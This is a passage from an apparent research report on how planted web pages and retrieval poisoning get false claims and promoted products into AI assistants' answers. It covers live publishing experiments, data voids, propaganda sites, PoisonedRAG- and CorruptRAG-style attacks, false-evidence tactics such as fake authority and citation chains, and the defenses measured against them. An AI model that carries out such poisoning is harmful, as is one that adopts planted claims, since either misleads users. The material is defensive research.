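On average, 12.7 of an assistant's 20 most cited domains let ordinary users publish. The researchers classified whole domains, not individual pages, so this doesn't mean that ordinary users wrote most of the cited pages. In April 2026 the researchers tried to open accounts and post harmless text on 22 such sites. On 15 of them the barriers to both steps were low or medium, and on 18 any review took only minutes or caused no visible delay. A source filter that judges a page by its domain either lets a planted post on such a site through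 or demotes the site's useful pages too.

### What happened to posts on those sites

Liu and colleagues then published 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine publishing sites that the assistants tended to cite. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented ergonomic keyboard, and the existing debate about junior programmers. Over the next seven days, they asked all ten assistants five questions a day about each topic.

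All of the ten assistants except DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen cited the invented concept within the week. They cited the other two topics much less.

| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Answers that cited an article | Share of answers after an assistant's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 63% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 36% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 16 | 19% |

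The last column excludes assistants that never cited an article and, for the others, the days before their first citation. It is useful for studying what happens after a search system finds a page, but it overstates how often a user would have come across one. Over the full week, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited an article. The researchers could have collected at most 350 answers per topic, so the weekly rates were at least 37% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the debate. A smaller share of all answers, 7.5%, contained a marker, because assistants sometimes cite a page without using its distinctive claims.

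The low rate for the debate suggests that existing coverage pushes planted pages out of the results. The keyboard complicates this explanation, since nobody had written about it either. But the questions about it were about comparing and buying keyboards, and plenty has been written about real ones. The amount of competing material on the question may matter more than whether the planted name is new. The experiment had only one topic of each kind, so it can't establish this, and Liu and colleagues don't claim a single cause.

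They also repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a toy, a theme park and a bookstore, using three posts for each. Nine of the topics appeared in at least one assistant's answers. Between zero and eight assistants cited each topic, with a median of five, so the first experiment's result of eight out of ten was at the top of the range. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post.

The topic that never appeared was an aroma storage box. When the researchers inspected the answers, the assistants seemed to have misread the product's name and searched for something else. A test that used only this topic would have made all ten assistants look perfectly resistant, although neither filtering nor skepticism was the cause.

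In another experiment, Liu and colleagues published two matching articles about each of five little-known travel destinations, one on a site that assistants cited often and one on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited site appeared first in all five cases. The researchers then added posts on the other sites. The best of those sites needed 20 posts before any assistant picked one up, and a self-hosted WordPress site was still uncited after 40.

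Assistants do sometimes use self-hosted websites. Germain's hot dog ranking was on his personal site, and the high-visibility pages in Guerra and colleagues' study were on a single established domain. Timing may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues watched the WordPress site for one week, but AI-related crawlers took ten days to reach Guerra and colleagues' pages, so some of the 40 posts may have gone uncited because no crawler had visited them yet.

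Publishing more posts on a frequently cited site seemed to increase citations, with diminishing returns. A topic with one post received 24 citations, and a topic with 20 posts received 128. Each number of posts was tested on a different invented topic, so differences between the topics may explain some of the increase. Still, the increase fits Germain's guess that his name beat Notopoulos's because it appeared on more pages.

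Marketing firms already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to publicize a fictional research technique, and Doubao cited one of the firm's posts and repeated its markers within an hour of publication. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

### Why ranking is a weak defense in a data void

Ranking can push a planted page down to fiftieth place only if there are 49 other pages to rank above it. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), both then at Microsoft, described this problem for ordinary search engines in *Data Voids*. Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated listings from weather and directory services. Hardly anyone searched for the name, so the search engines also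 had little data on which results earlier users had found helpful. Golebiewski and boyd judged that somebody could get a new website onto the first page fairly easily.

In their view, removing the bad pages doesn't solve the problem, because new ones can replace them as long as nobody has published anything better. They propose making sure that good pages exist, which neither a search company nor a model developer can do alone.

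A data void can also be temporary. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people rushed to search for a town that few had looked up before. Others spread false claims tying the attack to left-wing activists, and influenced the first page of results within hours, before reliable reports appeared. A similar gap may explain why Guerra and colleagues' invented claims about recent events did so well.

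Google partly addresses this problem in ordinary search by placing one of three warning banners above results it considers low in quality, low in relevance or rapidly changing (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*). Even without a banner, a person may notice that the results are a strange mixture of obscure sites. An assistant's summary can hide both signs, unless the search system passes the warning to the model or the model detects the problem from the thin results.

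### Kremlin-linked websites in chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It warned of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false claims so that language models learn them in training or find them through search.

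In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that gaps in reliable coverage better explain such answers. On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times from the United Kingdom and four times from Switzerland, collecting 416 answers. The chatbots supported a false claim in 21 answers (5%) and cited a Pravda site in 34 (8%).

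Three of the questions concerned well-known claims that news organizations had covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to these cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the 320 answers to the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers reason that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to broad questions too.

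The citations were confined to narrow questions, which is good evidence that coverage matters but doesn't rule out deliberate planting. A propagandist could choose topics precisely because little else exists on them. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this, and Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't exclude a targeted campaign, but they consider it unlikely for Pravda because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The publisher's intention makes little difference to someone testing an assistant, since the search system has the same pages to draw on either way.

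The 5% and NewsGuard's 33% are hard to compare. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard released neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules, and that it mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Odessa Journal reports a broader experiment, with 300 questions in five languages, in which about 18% of answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media. The share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative ones. The researchers also found that such citations were more likely in data voids.

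The results by product suggest that citations of suspect websites are a poor measure of resistance. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations and Grok-2 the other six. Gemini cited no Pravda sites but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so its errors must have come from other pages or from the model itself. Copilot supported false claims much less often than Gemini did.

None of these studies compares the same topic with and without good coverage. Guerra and colleagues point out that planted pages get through much more easily on some topics than on others, so comparing separate groups of topics would be unfair, and that planting falsehoods on a well-covered subject such as vaccines would raise further ethical problems. Using an invented topic would avoid both problems. A tester could measure how often the planted page appears when it is the only one on the topic,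 then publish several independent pages that contradict it and measure again. A second set of invented topics that received no new pages would show how much of the change was due to time passing.

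## What ranking and source filtering remove

Live tests can't isolate the effect of a company's ranking, so researchers who want to study a single component build their own small search system and run an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces only that part. For example, they swap one ranking method for another while keeping the answering model, the questions and the planted pages fixed. Then they measure how often planted pages reach the model's context and how often the final answers adopt the false claim.

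A tester needs to measure both how often planted pages reach the context and how often the model adopts the claims it reads. Suppose a new ranker cuts the share of questions for which a planted page reaches the context from 40% to 10%. If the model adopts half of the planted claims it reads, adoption falls from 20% to 5%. With a model that adopts only one in twenty, the same ranker change lowers adoption from 2% to 0.5%, and few users would have seen the claim even with the old ranker. The tester should also run both rankers with no planted pages, because a ranker that removes false pages may remove good ones too.

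### How search systems score a page

BM25, a standard keyword method, gives a page points for each word of the query that it contains. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long pages get fewer points for the same number of matches. Keyword methods need little computation but can miss pages that express the same idea in other words (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*).

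Embedding retrieval tries to match meaning instead. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text T for a question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the networks that encode the question and the text, and Sim measures how close the two embeddings are, often by the cosine of the angle between them.

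Neither score depends on who published the page or whether it is true. A clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same subject can have similar embeddings, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A false page that answers the question directly may outscore a true page that mentions the subject in passing.

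In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a large collection of texts to search. They planted one text per question, and it appeared among the top five results for 90% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attack. One attack used meaningless text tuned to match the question. The search gave this text a high similarity score and returned it every time, but GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer in only 2% of cases.

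A language model used as a reranker reads the query and the retrieved pages, then ranks the pages. It can draw on what it learned in training, so it may demote a page that looks wrong even if the developer asked it only to judge relevance. Some of what this report calls model disposition can therefore operate inside the pipeline, before the answering model sees any pages. Reranking with a language model takes much more computation than keyword scoring, which limits its use in large search systems.

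### Two rankers with the same answering model

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, compared BM25 with a language-model ranker, GPT-5-nano. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano also wrote the answers for both rankers, and the larger GPT-5-mini judged whether they were correct.

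The researchers then added two kinds of AI-written pages, in separate experiments. To imitate content farms, they had GPT-5-nano combine several of the original pages into a polished, search-optimized article. To make adversarial pages, they had the model write a clickbait draft without seeing the originals and then replace facts with plausible errors. They added one page per question in each of 20 rounds, until two thirds of the available pages were synthetic. The table gives the results after the last round.

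| Added pages | Ranker | Share of top ten results | Share of citations | Answer accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimized | BM25 | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.2% → 67.7% |
| Search-optimized | GPT-5-nano | 80.0% | 81.7% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Adversarial | BM25 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 68.2% → 65.6% |
| Adversarial | GPT-5-nano | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

A random choice of results would have contained 67% added pages. Both rankers favored the search-optimized pages over the originals, and the language model was no better than BM25 at excluding them. But the language model removed nearly all the adversarial pages, which made up almost a fifth of BM25's results.

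GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of the search-optimized pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the original web pages and 38.4% of the adversarial ones. A ranker that prefers search-optimized pages may therefore be choosing better answers, which would explain why accuracy held steady. The experiment shows that neither ranker preserves a variety of human-written sources, but it doesn't show how either would treat a polished but false page, the kind a careful publisher of planted content would produce. GPT-5-nano also wrote the pages it later ranked, and it may favor text in its own style.

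With BM25 ranking, adversarial pages made up 19% of the answering model's search results but only 0.5% of its citations, about a fortieth of what their share of the results would predict. The model may have been skeptical of them, or pages written without any source material may often have failed to answer the question. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, but changes of this size may be chance. With the language-model ranker, it had fallen by 1.8 points in an earlier round, when almost no adversarial pages were reaching the results.

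The ranker and the answering model largely filtered out the same adversarial pages. Replacing BM25 removed nearly all of these pages from the context, but it could reduce their share of citations by only half a percentage point because the answering model already rarely cited them. With an answering model more likely to cite adversarial pages, the same change of ranker would have prevented many more bad citations.

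### Weighting pages by their source

A search system can add the missing information about reliability by multiplying each page's similarity score by a weight for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon use

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s_d)

where q is the query, d is the document, s_d is its type of source and λ is the weight. They chose the weights by judgment for health information, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for user-generated posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

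Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the assistant passes three pages to its model. This example uses the researchers' weights and invented similarity scores.

| Page | Similarity | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post on a forum | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.360 |
| Personal blog | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.430 |
| News report | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.600 |
| Government health page | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.684 |
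| Peer-reviewed study | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Report by a charity | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.476 |

Ranking by similarity alone would give the model the planted post, the blog and the news report. With the weights, it gets the government page, the study and the news report, and the planted post drops from first place to last. The blog is also excluded, even if its author is a pharmacist who gives the right answer. If the planted page could pass as established news, its score would be 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, enough for second place. Source weighting also can't help in a data void where every page comes from the same kind of source, such as a forum, because it lowers every score by the same factor and leaves the planted post on top.

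The measured benefit was much smaller than in this example. The researchers put ten misleading documents into a collection of 120 and ran ten queries, keeping the top five results for each. Across these 50 results, the relevant share rose from 48% to 72% (12 more documents), but the planted share fell only from 32% to 28% (two fewer), so most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary documents. Planted documents became less common for four queries and more common for two, and every query still returned at least one.

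Even this small effect depended on the researchers labeling each document's source type in advance, and all the planted documents fell in the low-weight categories. Documents falsely labeled as higher-weight sources were harder to suppress. On the open web, a search system has to infer the type of source, and a publisher can imitate a news site. The researchers also did not measure final answers, so it is unclear whether removing the two planted documents would have changed a model's answer.

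*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates each source's reliability instead of assigning it. The system answers a set of factual questions from each source separately and takes a vote on each question. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answers; questions it can't answer don't count. More reliable sources get more weight in the next vote, and the process repeats until the weights settle.

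In one of the researchers' examples, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series and one gave November 2017. A simple majority vote would wrongly choose 2018. The vote weighted by estimated reliability chose 2017, because the first two sources had reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and the third had 0.89.

The researchers also tried the method on real claims by two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, using Google News and GPT-4o-mini. The estimated shares of accurate claims were close to the true shares, at 0.175 against 0.165 for one politician, 0.539 against 0.606 for the other, and 0.660 against 0.738 for the news account. The system judged 93% to 95% of the politicians' individual claims correctly but only 79.5% of the news account's. Fewer sources had covered the account's recent posts, and a newly planted claim would have even less coverage.

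### Filters that compare retrieved passages

Other defenses work on the passages a search has already returned. Most of them respond to PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The researchers added five false texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions. They put the texts directly into the collection, so the 97% doesn't account for any protection that web spam filters or site reputation might provide.

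*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which prevents one bad passage from influencing how the model reads the others. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, and the model answers the question from each group separately, so a single planted passage can change only one answer, however persuasive it is. In one version, software then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, and the model writes a final answer from the most common keywords without seeing the passages again.

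The researchers can therefore prove, for some questions, that a limited number of planted passages cannot spoil the answer, whatever text they contain. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer to 38%. The success rate of actual attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%. The models were of the GPT-3.5 generation, but the proof depends on the counting, not on how readily the model rejects false claims.

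The method works only if useful, genuine passages outnumber planted ones, and this condition can fail even for ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues examined the top five results for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most questions, fewer than three passages supported the correct answer. In a data void there may be none, and the planted claim would win the vote.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but then uses a second model to check which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest group of passages whose answers are all compatible. If passages 1, 2 and 3 tie with passages 1, 2 and 5, it keeps the first group because passage 3 ranks higher than passage 5. This treats search rank as evidence of reliability, which is reasonable for a well-covered topic but much less so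 where a planted page can easily rank first.

RAGDefender, by Kim and colleagues, looks for passages that resemble each other too closely. It groups the results, estimates how many are planted, and removes those that appear most often among the most similar pairs. When planted passages outnumbered the others four to one, it reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG, which requires most passages to be genuine, reduced it to 69%. RAGDefender averaged less than a second per question, and RobustRAG nearly ten seconds.

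The planted passages in these tests were near-copies of each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.976, compared with 0.309 for the good passages. A single planted page would have no near-copies for the filter to detect. On the open web, genuine pages may also be near-copies, as when many newspapers print the same agency report, so the filter might remove accurate pages and keep a false one. Results also varied with the surrounding system. In one setup with the older LLaMA-7B model and six planted passages for every good one, RAGDefender only reduced the attack success rate from 87% to 78%.

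*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes FilterRAG, a filter that judges each passage separately. A small language model answers the question from the passage, and the filter then measures how densely words related to the question and that answer occur in the text. It discards passages above a threshold, on the theory that planted texts pack these words together. It may also discard a good page that answers the question briefly.

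With GPT-4 on MS MARCO, the best filter threshold gave 84.0% accuracy and a 9% attack success rate. A stricter threshold reduced the success rate to 5% but also reduced accuracy to 62.4%, because the filter threw out good passages. The system gave the attacker's answer 5% of the time even with no planted text, so the stricter threshold removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

### What happens when the attack changes

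Edemacu and colleagues built their filter for PoisonedRAG and tested it only against that attack, so their results may not hold for others, such as CorruptRAG by Zhang and colleagues. CorruptRAG uses one planted text per question, where the original PoisonedRAG experiment used five. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 69% for PoisonedRAG when limited to one text. The table compares how three defenses affected CorruptRAG and an attack they handled better.

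| Defense | Success of the other attack | Success of CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore commands in the documents | Prompt injection: 78% → 63% | 94% → 94% |
| Language model that screens passages | Prompt injection: 6% after screening | 94% after screening |
| Extra correct passages | PoisonedRAG: 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% |

The screening model caught 95% of the prompt injections. On CorruptRAG it flagged 10% of the planted texts and 20% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. CorruptRAG presents false evidence without an explicit command, so a screen for commands has little to detect. The result for extra correct passages is more worrying, because adding them imitates good coverage of a topic. They nearly stopped PoisonedRAG, but a single CorruptRAG text usually succeeded despite them. Correct pages can outnumber a false one and still not prevent a wrong answer if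 the model reads them all together and gives the false one more weight.

Zhang and colleagues did not test RobustRAG, RAGDefender or FilterRAG against CorruptRAG. RobustRAG's guarantee would still hold for the questions it covers, since it allows the planted passage to contain any text. The other two rely on how planted texts look, which attackers can change. Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender against attackers who made their passages less alike, and it still reduced the success rate from 97% to 15%, but there were twice as many planted passages as good ones.

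*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works and found that many filters look for abnormal text, which is a weakness against newer attacks that use fluent text suited to its surroundings. Few researchers test a defense against an attacker who knows how it works. Of the 56 works mainly about defense, 54 address attacks on particular questions known in advance, but someone promoting a product would want to influence the answer to any question about it. The survey also warns against ranking defenses by their published success rates, because the tests differ in what attackers can do and how many texts they can plant.

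### What each choice costs

A developer choosing among these methods has to decide how many good sources to give up. A block list by itself removes few of them, but it works only on sites already identified, and a publisher can move to a new site. Blocking a large site that is open to the public also removes its useful pages, and none of these experiments measures that loss.

An allow list is safer against unknown sites but excludes every good source left off the list. The nearest evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues, who compared using the four most reliable sources overall with using the four most reliable that had something relevant to the question. With 1,000 sources to choose from, accuracy was 68.9% for the first method and 76.8% for the second. With only five sources, the difference was less than one percentage point. A short list of excellent sites could lead to about eight fewer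 correct answers per hundred questions because those sites don't cover the subject. The loss from a real allow list might be larger or smaller, depending on how well the list fits the users' questions.

Changing the number of results is a weak defense. More results can bring in pages that contradict a planted claim, but they also give planted pages more places to appear. Zhang and colleagues found that the CorruptRAG attack succeeded about equally often with anywhere from 5 to 30 results. In tests by Shen and colleagues on Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini without a defense answered 66.6% of questions correctly with ten results and 65.4% with fifty. With a prompt injection in the top result, accuracy was 31.2% with ten results and 30.2% with fifty, so the extra pages did not weaken the attack.

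The same tests can be used to estimate what share of questions attackers must reach before a passage filter improves overall accuracy. With ten results, RobustRAG scored 60.4% without an attack and 57.6% with one. Compared with no defense, it lost 6.2 points on clean questions and gained 26.4 on attacked ones. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if attackers had reached more than 6.2 ÷ (6.2 + 26.4), or 19%, of the questions. Shen and colleagues' own method scored 66.0% without an attack and 59.6% with one, so it would raise overall accuracy once attackers had reached about 2% of the questions.

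These thresholds come from prompt injection attacks, although the researchers report similar trends for planted false statements. They also depend on the task. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies, RobustRAG lowered the quality score from 81 to 61.2 out of 100 even without an attack, because a list of keywords leaves out most of what a long answer needs. The calculation counts every wrong answer equally, but for medical questions a developer might reasonably accept more missing answers in exchange for fewer planted ones.

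## Testing the model with the search results held fixed

Keeping the search results fixed and replacing the model measures what the model contributes, just as replacing the ranker while keeping the model fixed measures what the pipeline contributes. The tester stores the results for each question, adds planted pages, and gives the same set to every model through the same harness. P(retrieved) and P(kept in context, given retrieved) are then close to 1, so the share of answers that adopt the claim estimates P(adopted, given in context). If one model adopts the claim in 5% of cases and another in 50%, ranking and filtering can't explain the gap.

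Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, describes one way to hold the search results fixed. The model calls what looks like an ordinary search tool, but the tool returns results that the researcher chose in advance. This separates which pages a search engine returns from which pages the model uses.

Testers fix the evidence to different degrees. In the strictest version, the model has to answer from a frozen set of pages, so every model reads the same text but none can search for more. *DRNOISE* (2026) instead fixes the collection of pages that the models search. Each model writes its own queries and is tested on two versions of the collection, one clean and one with misleading evidence added. This is closer to normal use, but a model may never see the misleading pages because of how it words its queries. The main experiment by Chen and colleagues falls between these two approaches.

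### How the SearchGEO experiment works

Chen and colleagues call their setup SearchGEO, after generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI-generated answers will use it. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they prepared a reference answer, checked it against sources such as the American Diabetes Association's guidelines, and chose a product or service for the planted pages to promote. One question is about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and its planted pages promote a made-up supplement.

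A program called a search proxy sits between the model and the web. It stores Google results for each question and for related searches, and returns up to ten at a time. The model's first search always gets the stored results for the main question, whatever its wording. Later searches get stored results if they are close enough in meaning to a stored query. Otherwise, the proxy sends them to live Google search and adds no planted pages to the results. All the models therefore start from the same evidence, but a model that keeps searching can find more.

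Each model answered each question once with no planted content (the clean baseline) and once under each of six attacks. That makes 308 cases per model, 264 of them with an attack. After the researchers corrected one scoring error, the 572 clean runs contained no recommendations of the planted target. So when a target appears in an answer, the planted pages are almost certainly the cause.

Two of the attacks hide an instruction or a false statement from human visitors. A third puts the claim in the short extract shown with a search result but leaves it out of the page itself. The other three use false evidence in plain view:

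- False authority is a single page that appears to come from an institution or an expert.
- Apparent agreement is three pages of different kinds that support the claim without mentioning each other.
- A citation chain is three pages in which the second cites the first and the third cites both.

The planted pages replace the top result or the top three, so most of the ten results are still genuine. GPT-5.4 mini then judges whether the answer recommends the target. A recommendation counts even if the answer adds a general caveat, such as advice to consult a professional.

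### Results for 13 models

The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The search counts include the clean runs.

| Model | All six attacks | False authority | Apparent agreement | Citation chain | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 | 1.17 |
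| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 | 2.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 | 1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 4.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 1.50 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 1.60 |
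| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 2.69 |
| Average | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 2.22 |

The first column understates how often visible false evidence works, because it includes three attacks that hardly ever succeeded. On the three visible attacks alone, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the planted target in 55% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 25%.

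Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 264 cases, but its true rate under these conditions could still be a few percent. If the cases are independent and each has a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, which is 1.1% for 264 cases. But the 264 cases reuse the same 44 questions, so they may not be independent, and using 44 as n would raise the limit to about 7%.

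The 12.5% for Haiku 4.5 is 33 successful attacks out of 264. Anthropic makes both models, and they ran in the same harness with the same starting search results. Anthropic's search system wasn't used in the test, so it can't explain the difference. A report that "Claude" resists planted content is therefore incomplete without the name of the model.

The smaller OpenAI and DeepSeek models also did worse than the larger ones from the same company. Both attacks that fooled GPT-5.4 mini also fooled GPT-5.4 nano. But a smaller model sometimes resists attacks that fool a larger one. For example, 23 of the attacks that fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

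The success rate of apparent agreement also varied by subject. It was 42.0% for legal cases and 38.5% for consumer technology, but only 10.5% for finance and 8.4% for health.

### Why false evidence works better than instructions

Hidden instructions rarely succeeded, and claims placed only in the search extract succeeded in 1.2% of cases. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to recognize and refuse instructions from web pages. False evidence instead gives the model reasons that would justify the recommendation if true, and the model draws the conclusion itself.

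In the main results, the three-page attacks did better than the single-page attack, but they also used different kinds of pages. The researchers therefore varied the number of planted pages separately, testing only Gemini 3 Flash. The apparent-agreement attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source supporting the claim, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Showing the same authoritative page two or three times made little difference. These extra copies displaced genuine results just as extra sources did, so the loss of genuine pages probably doesn't explain the increase.

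Repetition may matter in other settings. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which used invented facts, found that models generally preferred more credible sources, but that repeating information could reverse this preference.

Chen and colleagues also varied the position of the three agreeing pages within the ten results. The attack succeeded in 77.3% of cases with the pages at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. For citation chains, the rates were 69.0%, 64.3% and 65.1%. Chance could explain all of these differences, but with only about 44 cases per position, the test could easily miss a real effect of 10 or 20 percentage points.

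Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found that a single altered page had much more effect when it ranked first. They collected ten search results for each of 225 products and replaced a real brand's name with an invented one in some of the pages. When the only altered page ranked first, the two most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases, compared with 1% to 4% when it ranked second to tenth. Three agreeing pages may support each other wherever they appear, while a lone page may need to rank first. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, which could also explain the difference in results.

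If position matters, then P(adopted, given in context) depends on the ranker as well as the model. A ranker could lower adoption by moving a lone planted page from first place to fourth, even though the page still reaches the context.

### How the resistant models resist

Chen and colleagues describe three patterns among the more resistant models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources. GPT-5.4 mini ran two or more searches in only 19% of cases, and the researchers suggest that it relied on information from its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched more than any other model, and its searches were the most varied.

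DeepSeek V4 Pro's extra searches may have helped more here than they would on the open web. It averaged 1.57 live searches per case, and none returned a planted page, whereas a real publisher could also prepare pages for follow-up questions. The number of searches alone doesn't predict resistance. MiniMax M2.7 searched about as little as GPT-5.4 mini but had a success rate of 17.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 3.59 searches with a rate of 20.1%.

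These explanations come from observing the models, not from an experiment that changed one habit at a time. Another test casts doubt on the explanation for GPT-5.4 mini. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. GPT-5.4 mini gave the wrong answer 72.0% of the time, and 66.0% of the time even on questions it had answered correctly without searching.

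A model that simply relied on its own knowledge would not have abandoned so many correct answers. The other search results may explain more of the difference. In SearchGEO, seven to nine of the ten results in the first search were genuine, so GPT-5.4 mini could recommend a product that those pages supported. Yang and colleagues changed the relevant claims throughout the results, so little or nothing contradicted the false answer. Their test resembles a data void in this respect, even though the subjects were familiar.

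Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee a model will reject the claim. In the same study, a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in 59% of the cases where it went on to adopt the false answer from its search results. Luo and Chen found that when models mentioned an invented brand and then rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they were fooled by it. They conclude that only sustained scrutiny catches the fake, although the correlation doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes rejection.

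Experiments that turned reasoning on and off gave conflicting results. In Luo and Chen's test, turning reasoning on raised by 18 percentage points the rate at which invented brands fooled Qwen3.5-9B. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B was fooled 34.2% of the time with reasoning on, down from 50.3% with it off. The effects may differ because only the second experiment let the model search repeatedly.

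### Silent shifts

A model may decline to recommend a planted product but still change its answer because of it, which Chen and colleagues call a silent shift. A judge measures this shift by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 according to how far it has moved from the reference answer toward the attacker's aim. At 0.25, the answer mentions the product neutrally; at 0.5, it offers the product as one option with some hedging; and at 1, it recommends the product and states the planted claims as fact.

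Clean answers also differ somewhat from the reference answers, with an average score of 0.106. The researchers therefore calculate

shift = score with planted pages − score without planted pages

An answer has shifted silently if it does not endorse the target but its shift is at least 0.3. For example, if a model's clean answer scores 0.10 and its answer after an attack scores 0.45, the shift is 0.35.

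Silent shifts occurred in 183 of the 2,973 failed attacks, or 6.2%. The rate was 15.0% for failed citation chains, 9.6% for false authority and 8.8% for apparent agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 24 silent shifts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight, so Sonnet's 0.0% doesn't mean the planted pages never influenced its answers. The pages could also make a model more cautious. On finance questions, Sonnet's answers moved an average of 0.11 away from the attacker's aim.

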